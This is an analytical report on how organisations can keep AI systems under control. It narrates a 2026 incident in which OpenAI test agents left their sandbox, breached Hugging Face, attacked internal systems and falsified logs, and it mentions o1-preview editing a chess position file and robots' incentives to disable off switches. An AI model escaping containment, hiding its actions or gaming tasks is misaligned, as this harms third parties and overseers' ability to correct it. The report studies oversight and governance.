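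| 2026 | What staff saw or did | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Sharing notes and ways to get online |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and saw the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Using administrator access they had gained the day before |
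| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests | Had lost their message board |
| 8–13 July | Staff did not yet know of the new activity | Built another message board, got online again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe | Attacking OpenAI's internal systems |
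| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face, and they stopped the tests | Had gained full control of a research cluster |

About eight weeks passed between the first sightings and the discovery of what the agents had done. Responders at OpenAI found the message board during that time, on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge of detection and response either did not know it existed or did not see why it mattered.

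Staff had technical control for much of this time, and they took the service offline on 5 July. But they lacked institutional control, because one part of the company had the information and another made the decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can decide to stop a run, which suggests that this was also unclear at the time.

The on-call staff's advice in June may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now, because they were watching a test of hacking ability, in which some suspicious activity is normal. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later, because agents in other runs could have found a way out. But it would have given people a reason to ask what the message board was for. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response,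 while the blog post says that they "should have".

### A fault in the model or in the company?

The UN panel draws two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents.

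In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel discusses the incident mainly as a failure of the model, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They worry that this presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and distracts from ordinary legal liability.

The record of 27 June supports them, because stopping the test that day required no advance in AI training. They are less fair to the panel, which did criticise the company's security and called for safeguards on "the system around" the AI as well as the AI itself. Both explanations are also needed to account for the harm. Agents that stayed within their task would have done no harm even in a badly watched environment, and better oversight would have caught these agents sooner.

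### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also might not have prevented the break-in, since the people who received one on 27 June decided to let the test continue.

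A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitors. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule requires evidence for continuing a test instead of evidence for stopping it, which is what Green wants for whole systems. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

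An agent can still do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had shared working credentials with one another. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could go by after detection before anyone has to pause anything. The company says it eventually wants the most severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

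### Where oversight has worked

Oversight of single decisions has worked best where the overseer knew something that the machine did not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI working together did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the stronger of the two when that was the people, and worse when it was the AI. The Allegheny workers and the best tenth of the bail judges fit this pattern, since both used information that the algorithm lacked. The pattern also means that an arrangement that works today can stop working after the developer improves the model, so an organisation would have to test it again.

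Having people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's can also help, because it gives them something to compare the advice with. Green finds some experimental support for this approach, but it takes more time, so a hospital could not ask it of a nurse who has ten seconds for each name. Overseers also need permission to disagree, and the experiments on accountability suggest that they check more carefully when they expect to answer for their accuracy than when they are measured on speed.

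For agents, the more promising approach is to decide in advance when the system must stop. Stock exchanges automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, because no official could react quickly enough. The University of York article calls this an automated off switch and treats it as a form of human control, because people set the limits and decided to let the system run. The switch works only if it can reliably recognise trouble and stopping is safe. A self-driving car needs perhaps tens of seconds to reach the side of the road, and an autonomous ship may need several days to reach port. An agent that has moved half a company's records to a new database may have to finish or undo the job before anyone can safely turn it off.

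## How could an organisation show that it controls its AI systems?

An organisation can show that it controls an AI system by making claims that an outsider could check and find false. If it says "Our head of lending stopped the system in four minutes on 14 September", a regulator can ask to see the log. A statement such as "We take oversight seriously" does not show control, because nothing that happens later could contradict it.

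Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal on this idea. They define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Whoever holds this capacity must also answer for failing to use it. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or recommend a halt does not have control.

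### Three questions and a test for the answers

Everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses the most advanced AI would answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Rosenbacke and colleagues require four things in every answer, so that a communications department can't answer all three questions with warm statements of support. Each answer must name a person, not a committee, give the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so, and include a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or state that neither has happened. An answer that lacks any of the four counts as a non-answer.

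The number of stops is a poor measure of control, because frequent stops could mean either alert supervisors or careless work beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which shows whether objections have any effect before a stop becomes necessary.

### A bank's loan agent

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to approve or refuse personal loans of up to $20,000. The agent handles 600 applications a day, and the bank updates it often. As a user of AI, the bank has to answer the third question by explaining what happens when the agent changes faster than staff can check it. The people and figures in the table are invented.

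| Question | Weak answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside can say no? | "Our AI committee oversees all lending models." | Helen Marsh, head of personal lending, has had the power to stop the agent since 2 March. Staff have challenged 31 decisions about it, and she changed nine. Stopping it took four minutes in a test on 14 September, with an outside auditor watching. |
| Who outside checks? | "We work closely with independent experts." | Peter Osei, whose salary comes from a fund shared by 12 banks, has read the full record since 1 June. He has objected to six decisions, and the bank changed four. He can suspend the agent but has never used or tested that power. |
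| What if changes outrun checking? | "We test every update thoroughly." | Since 1 June, updates have taken 10 days to build and 16 to check. Joan Pike, head of testing, releases none until the check on the previous one is complete. In August she held one back for six days. |

The weak answers may all be true, and the committee may be excellent, but a customer can't check. The checkable answers include the fact that nobody has tried using Osei's power to suspend the agent, which the bank might prefer to hide. Testing can also reveal faults that a written procedure would not. In the September test, for instance, the agent might have stopped in four minutes while a program it had started kept sending refusal letters for another eleven.

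Numbers also let outsiders work out how much the checking can achieve. Suppose staff recheck 40 randomly chosen decisions a day and recognise every wrong one they see. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, the staff have a 55% chance of finding at least one on a given day, and a 98% chance within five days. By then the agent has made 3,000 decisions, about 60 of them wrong. That many errors may be tolerable if the bank can reopen a refused application, but not if the agent makes payments that nobody can recover.

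The bank's answers show that Marsh can stop the agent, but not whether she should. Even good answers to all three questions would not show that the bank lends fairly. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) distinguishes three levels at which people can judge software that predicts credit risk: whether the score reflects the borrower's actual risk, whether the software works properly when real loan officers and applicants use it, and whether lending as a whole discriminates unduly against some groups.

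### Decision records and a register of agents

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that would provide the information needed for such answers. One is a decision record, which staff begin before anyone acts on the decision. They record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether people could still stop or undo the decision, then add the outcome later. Releasing a model may be the last of hundreds of decisions, so the record must also cover earlier ones, such as which test incidents to class as minor.

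An outside supervisor reads the full record, and the public gets a summary that names the person who made the decision but not those who objected. Withholding objectors' names is meant to let junior staff object without being punished. The objection has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the project going ahead.

If serious harm follows, a public review examines how the person made the decision as well as the outcome. The review would fault them for ignoring a warning without a written reason, but not for a reasonable decision that ended badly. Judging people by results alone can make them avoid difficult cases, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

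AI agents need an extra entry in the record because they keep running after the person who set them up has moved on, and they store that person's instruction but not the reason for it. In a 2026 survey, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running in their systems, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough.

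Their agent register gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. For the loan agent, the entry might name Marsh as owner, give "decide personal loans up to $20,000" as the purpose, let the agent read credit files but not change interest rates, and expire on 31 December. If Marsh left and nobody took over, the agent would stop at the end of the year instead of running indefinitely. A separate system must log what the agent does, because the agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident falsified their own logs.

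### A supervisor with the power to stop

Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt a system or a decision, as opposed to advising a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to give it to an independent team inside each leading AI laboratory. The team would have the same access as employees, and could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power;
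- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting agents act outside an isolated test environment.

A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the laboratory's board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the authority to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. All the participating laboratories would contribute to a fund that pays the team, so that no laboratory pays its own supervisors directly.

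The model is banking, where supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 shows the limits of that model, because having the authority to stop something does not ensure that anyone will use it in time. The Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its broad powers, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend.

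No law yet requires such a supervisor, so its authority would have to begin with a contract. This also has a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. But a laboratory told to stop years of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore expect lasting supervision to need legislation. For now they ask only for publication, which a laboratory can do alone and without slowing down. It could begin with a "governance map" showing who holds each power and who can override them.

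### Time to build and time to check

The remaining measure consists of two published times for each new generation of a model. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review with contents fixed in advance.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every three months, and its only review team needs four months to review each one. The table counts months from the start of the first training run.

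| Model | Ready in month | Review finished in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 5 months |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 6 months |
| 4 | 12 | 19 | 7 months |

The delay grows by a month with every model because each one has to wait for the team to finish reviewing the previous one. Hiring a second team would keep the delay at four months. But even then, each review would end a month after the next model was ready, so the findings would come too late to influence how the laboratory trained that model.

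Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" to mean unresolved findings that a laboratory carries into the next generation. They do not claim that checking must be quicker than building, or that a long review is a good one. The times taken to check and build are a warning sign, but the decision to pause should follow a rule that the laboratory publishes in advance, stating what it must finish checking before its next big step. Joan Pike's rule at the bank is a small example.

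### Fifty precedents

To show that none of this is new, the paper lists 50 older mechanisms and marks which part of its argument each illustrates. Of these, 14 concern who inside an organisation can say no, 13 concern outside checks, 10 concern checking that keeps pace with action, and 5 concern publicity. The other 8 illustrate the argument as a whole. The list includes football referees, the quarantine of ships, the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it, and the jury of goldsmiths that has tested Britain's coins for seven centuries.

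Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This matters to them because they want a single laboratory to go first. Some of their examples fit this conclusion badly. The 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites required both governments to sign, and central banks from many countries agreed on the rules for how much capital banks must hold.

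Other examples have more than one possible explanation. For four centuries the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, argue against each candidate for sainthood. It removed the office's power in 1983, and Pope John Paul II then canonised saints at a record rate. But the same reform simplified the rest of the procedure, and the pope wanted more saints from more countries, so the change to the office may explain only part of the increase.

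The list's four compilers chose its entries to illustrate their principles, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such mechanisms succeed. They say the examples are not evidence that the arrangements would work for AI. They also say that research on regulation, accountability and reliable organisations helps to explain why the measures take the form they do and how they might fail, but does not establish that they will work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might gain if organisations adopted the idea.

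### Tests, audits and guidance

Other instruments cover parts of the problem that a decision record cannot. Clause 9 of the ISO/IEC specification covers testing technical control. It separates verification, which in engineering means checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it serves its purpose in use. For the loan agent, a functional test would check whether the stop command works. A non-functional test might measure how long the agent takes to stop on the busiest day of the month. The clause also covers retrospective validation, which for the bank could mean going through logs to see whether past interventions had the intended effect.

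A few successful tests are only weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If it works 10 times out of 10, the bank can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 26% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, the bank would need about 300 successes in a row. These figures assume that the tests resemble a real emergency and that the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test. More tests would also not show whether Marsh would be willing to give the order.

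Internal audit examines how an organisation developed a system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describes the best-known design for AI. Employees outside the product team carry out the audit in five stages before a product's launch. They decide what the audit will cover, map who is involved, collect the documents, test the system, and judge the results against the company's stated principles. These auditors can see training data and design documents that companies rarely show outsiders, and can find a problem while it is still easy to fix. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and nothing obliges the company to publish their findings or act on them.

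Events at Google soon illustrated that weakness. Two of the paper's contributors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led the company's AI ethics team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

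Some lawmakers then turned to outside auditors. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. That discretion makes the duty to publish hard to enforce.

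Singapore's government wrote its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, for organisations like the bank. The framework advises them to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, make people meaningfully accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give its users the information they need. It also recommends that people approve certain actions before the agent takes them, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. It suggests giving each agent an identity that links it to a person or department, which is similar to an agent register.

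This guidance would help the bank more with daily practice than three public questions. But it is voluntary, and a bank's statement that it follows the framework does not prove that it controls its AI systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues give much less advice on how to control an agent, but they specify what an outsider should be able to see. The bank could use the Singaporean guidance to design its controls, the ISO/IEC tests to find out whether they work, and the four-part answers to report the results.

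### An evaluator that can judge but not stop

Some AI companies already let outsiders check their claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached the same conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

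METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The internal version contained examples that public readers could not see, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since accepted closer scrutiny. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), six METR staff moved into the company's offices, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require the evaluators to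 redact certain sensitive findings.

In November, after a review with much greater access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more specific point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR can publish its view, but Anthropic decides what to do about it, whereas a bank supervisor with a similar finding could order the bank to hold back a product.

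In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

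Funding raises the same concern. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar approach, but these evaluators don't yet receive either kind of funding.

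Gyges is persuasive about authority, but an evaluator with no power to stop anything may still reveal problems. Anthropic's first search of its test records found only three of the four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found the fourth case in records the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

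That larger search relied on Claude, Anthropic's own model, to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. People could not have read them all in a reasonable time, but a model may share the blind spots of the models it checks. One of the fifty mechanisms is the ancient legal rule that a single witness is not enough, and Rosenbacke and colleagues count one model checking another as a single witness.

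The timing of a check also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught OpenAI's runaway agents, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the incident support the argument. Apollo's companion piece, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

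### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly describe what the three had shared or with whom.

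The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. The letter also warns that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

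Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, such as details that could help someone attack its systems, and safety researchers can break a reasonable rule. But a company could also use a vague rule to punish staff who tell an evaluator something embarrassing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which is a narrower question than whether they may object to a decision. Neither account says that the three had tried to stop a particular project.

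A decision record might have settled some of this. If OpenAI had written down before METR's investigation what staff could share and who could approve exceptions, a supervisor could have compared what the researchers did with the rule. Staff elsewhere would also know what they are allowed to say. Without such a rule, employees are safest telling evaluators as little as possible, so even generous access would reveal less.

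### Paperwork, gaming and capture

All this could produce more documents without more control. Organisations often adopt a respectable procedure and then carry on as before, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect many laboratories to publish answers that are fluent, plausible and impossible to check. Kroll points out that many organisations have suffered data breaches after auditors certified that they followed the recommended security practices. Requiring a tested stop is the best protection against this, because faking a stop in front of an observer is harder than writing a policy.

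Once the numbers matter, people will also manipulate them. Marsh could encourage her staff to raise 30 trivial objections and accept them all to make the bank look open to challenge. A laboratory could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. The proposed remedy is for the supervisor to keep the raw logs and examine a sample of decisions. This would make cheating harder, but the supervisor would still have to judge which objections were trivial.

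That judgement is worth little if the organisation has captured the supervisor, so that the supervisor serves its interests. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be false. Rosenbacke and colleagues would test independence by asking who pays the supervisor and who can dismiss them. They also suggest fixed terms, and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the laboratory. But few people understand the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked for a laboratory or will do so. Someone would also have to check the supervisor, and someone else would have to check that person. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this chain has no end, and want each body in it to publish its funding, decisions and mistakes.

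The authority to stop an AI system can also do harm even when nobody has captured it. A low threshold for stopping would interrupt safe and useful work, and a supervisor who expects to be blamed for disasters but not for delays will tend to stop too much. The largest laboratories could most easily afford the fixed costs of records and reviews, which could leave them with fewer competitors.

Control is hardest to show for openly released models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run it, and there is no company where a supervisor could sit. The developer could still publish a decision record and the two times for each release. The outside check would have to happen before the weights are published, because afterwards the developer can't stop anything and control depends on whoever runs the model. A bank that built its loan agent on an open model could answer all three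 questions about the agent, since Marsh could stop it on the bank's own computers. A fraudster who downloaded the same model would keep no register, and perhaps nobody else would know that the agent existed.

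## Can AI systems more capable than people be kept under control?

A bank's head of lending can stop an AI loan agent partly because the agent can't prevent her from doing so, but a more capable system might be able to. A "superintelligence" is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The leading models of 2026 already outperform most people at many, but not all, tasks. Some researchers believe that people could never control a superintelligence, while others see control as an ordinary engineering problem.

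### Four ways to stop a car

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can have both complete control over a superintelligence and complete safety from it. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | Why Yampolskiy thinks it fails |
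|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Literal obedience is dangerous when an order is careless, ambiguous or malicious |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | The passenger gives up some control for some safety, with no guarantee of either |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at a rest stop | The trade-off is the same, and the car may guess wrong |
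| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because the passenger would benefit from a workout | The car is in charge |

He also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. A system given the order "Disobey!" can obey only by disobeying, so it violates the order whatever it does. This proves that no system can follow every order that can be put into words. But ISO/IEC's two conditions, that a system show its state and carry out instructions, apply to a limited set of target states, and the order to stop is not paradoxical.

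Yampolskiy argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values were better than ours, and therefore different. He says it would then have to force its values on people or replace them with people who shared those values. But an adviser with the same values as ours could still be useful if it knew more than we do, just as a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants can still tell him something he didn't know.

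Much of his argument depends on requiring 100% certainty in the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and that a system with deliberately limited abilities could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. For a superintelligence he rejects partial safety, because humanity's existence may be at stake. Regulators accept a small risk that an airliner will crash, but they can investigate a crash and improve the next aeroplane. People might not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligence.

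Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from more than a dozen fields. If controlling AI requires solving a smaller problem that has no solution, then control is impossible. Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no way of combining voters' rankings into a single ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and an AI system that tried to follow everyone's wishes would face the same difficulty. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of whatever it regulates, and people can't model a mind far more capable than their own.

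These theorems are sound, but people may be able to control AI systems without doing what the theorems prove impossible, just as countries hold useful elections despite Arrow's theorem. A person can cut off a machine's power without a model of its thoughts, as long as the machine can't prevent it. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence could prevent it, which the theorems don't establish either way.

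### Why no program can check every program

The impossibility result that bears most directly on AI comes from the theory of computation. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, define containment as stopping a system from acting whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. They prove that no program can do this for every possible system:

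1. Suppose someone had written a program called Harm, which could examine any other program and its input and always tell correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so Harm could be used to find out whether any program finishes.
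4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can find this out in every case. Harm therefore cannot exist.

For example, T might search through the whole numbers for an exception to an unproved mathematical rule. Harm would then have to prove the rule to show that the new program was harmless. A box that never let the system do anything would still contain it, but nobody would have a reason to build a superintelligence and keep it in such a box.

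The proof is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program and that its input would be as complex as the world. They concede that people can use approximate methods, which in the best case leave an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The theorem therefore rules out a perfect test but not one that is wrong once in a billion cases.

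CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, gives the standard reply. Engineers can check particular programs, especially ones they wrote to be easy to check, even though no procedure can check every program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also build a very capable AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, just as people could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper but choose calculations that serve some purpose.

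Yampolskiy had already noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved safe, instead of trying to prove properties of a finished model. Each system would also be guaranteed to stop.

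Alfonseca and colleagues doubt this could work for a superintelligence. Engineers have used formal proofs for restricted tasks such as scheduling trains, but a system meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would need to account for far more of the world. CSER concedes part of this point, because a program that is predictable in principle may still be too complicated to predict in practice.

Yampolskiy accepts that developers could in theory design a checkable system but doesn't expect them to. A large AI conference may attract 10,000 people, he notes, and its safety workshop about 100. By his estimate, even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. This is a poor estimate, since workshop attendance is weak evidence of who builds the leading models or how. But his conclusion is closer to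 the truth, because developers that employ many safety researchers still train large neural networks, whose behaviour they have to discover by testing. The standard reply shows that checkable systems are possible, but today's most capable models are not checkable in that way.

### Control as ordinary engineering

Bryson and Theodorou (2019) take almost the opposite view to Yampolskiy's in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the legal and technical problems of control as "fairly well understood and amenable to engineering". They see the obstacle as a lack of social and political will to hold people accountable for the AI systems they build, own and operate.

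Bryson and Theodorou's technical method is to divide a system into modules and restrict what each one can learn or change. A driverless car might have one module that plans routes, another that tracks traffic and a third that moves the car. The traffic module can keep learning without altering the map, and neither it nor the route planner can turn the wheel. Such limits also help the system learn, because it has fewer possibilities to search. They mock the idea that a chess computer would shoot the person who comes to turn it off at night, since no program for learning chess contains any representation of its power switch or has access to a gun.

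Developers have since changed how they build AI. A large language model learns from a wide range of text, including text about power switches, and stores what it learns in a single network that nobody has divided into modules with known functions. Companies then connect the model to tools. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research told several models to win a game against a strong chess program. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces instead of trying to win through play. Bryson and Theodorou's remark is still true of programs built only to play chess, but companies now often give the task to a general model.

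Their main principle has held up better than their example. Developers can restrict what a model can reach, even if they may be unable to isolate parts of its knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, learned this from its own failure. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing.

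This was the kind of engineering Bryson and Theodorou recommend, and an organisation willing to answer for its mistake did it within weeks. But it made the agents' surroundings safer without making the agents themselves safer, so the protection lasts only as long as the agents can't find a way through it.

### Giving a system a reason to accept correction

A different approach is to design a system so that it has a reason to let people correct it. This is hard because almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay on. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched the robot off.

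*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a simple model. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't certain what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person knows which case it is, the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because the person's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

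Waiting helps only if the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of the action's value. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −20 and assumes that a fallible person errs equally often in good and bad cases.

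| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who is always right | Highest error rate at which waiting is still as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% confident will therefore wait for a person's decision only if that person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. This is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a system far more capable than its overseers might wrongly judge all of them too unreliable to be given one.

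They also derive a general formula for the case in which the robot's estimates follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option, μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. The term E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as it gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot has most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the person is good at telling good actions from bad ones.

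Developers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because a system with no idea what people want is useless. Excess uncertainty does more harm when the system has more actions to choose from. The model covers only a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what she wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that the incentive to defer can also fail if programmers make a mistake in the system's initial beliefs about what people value.

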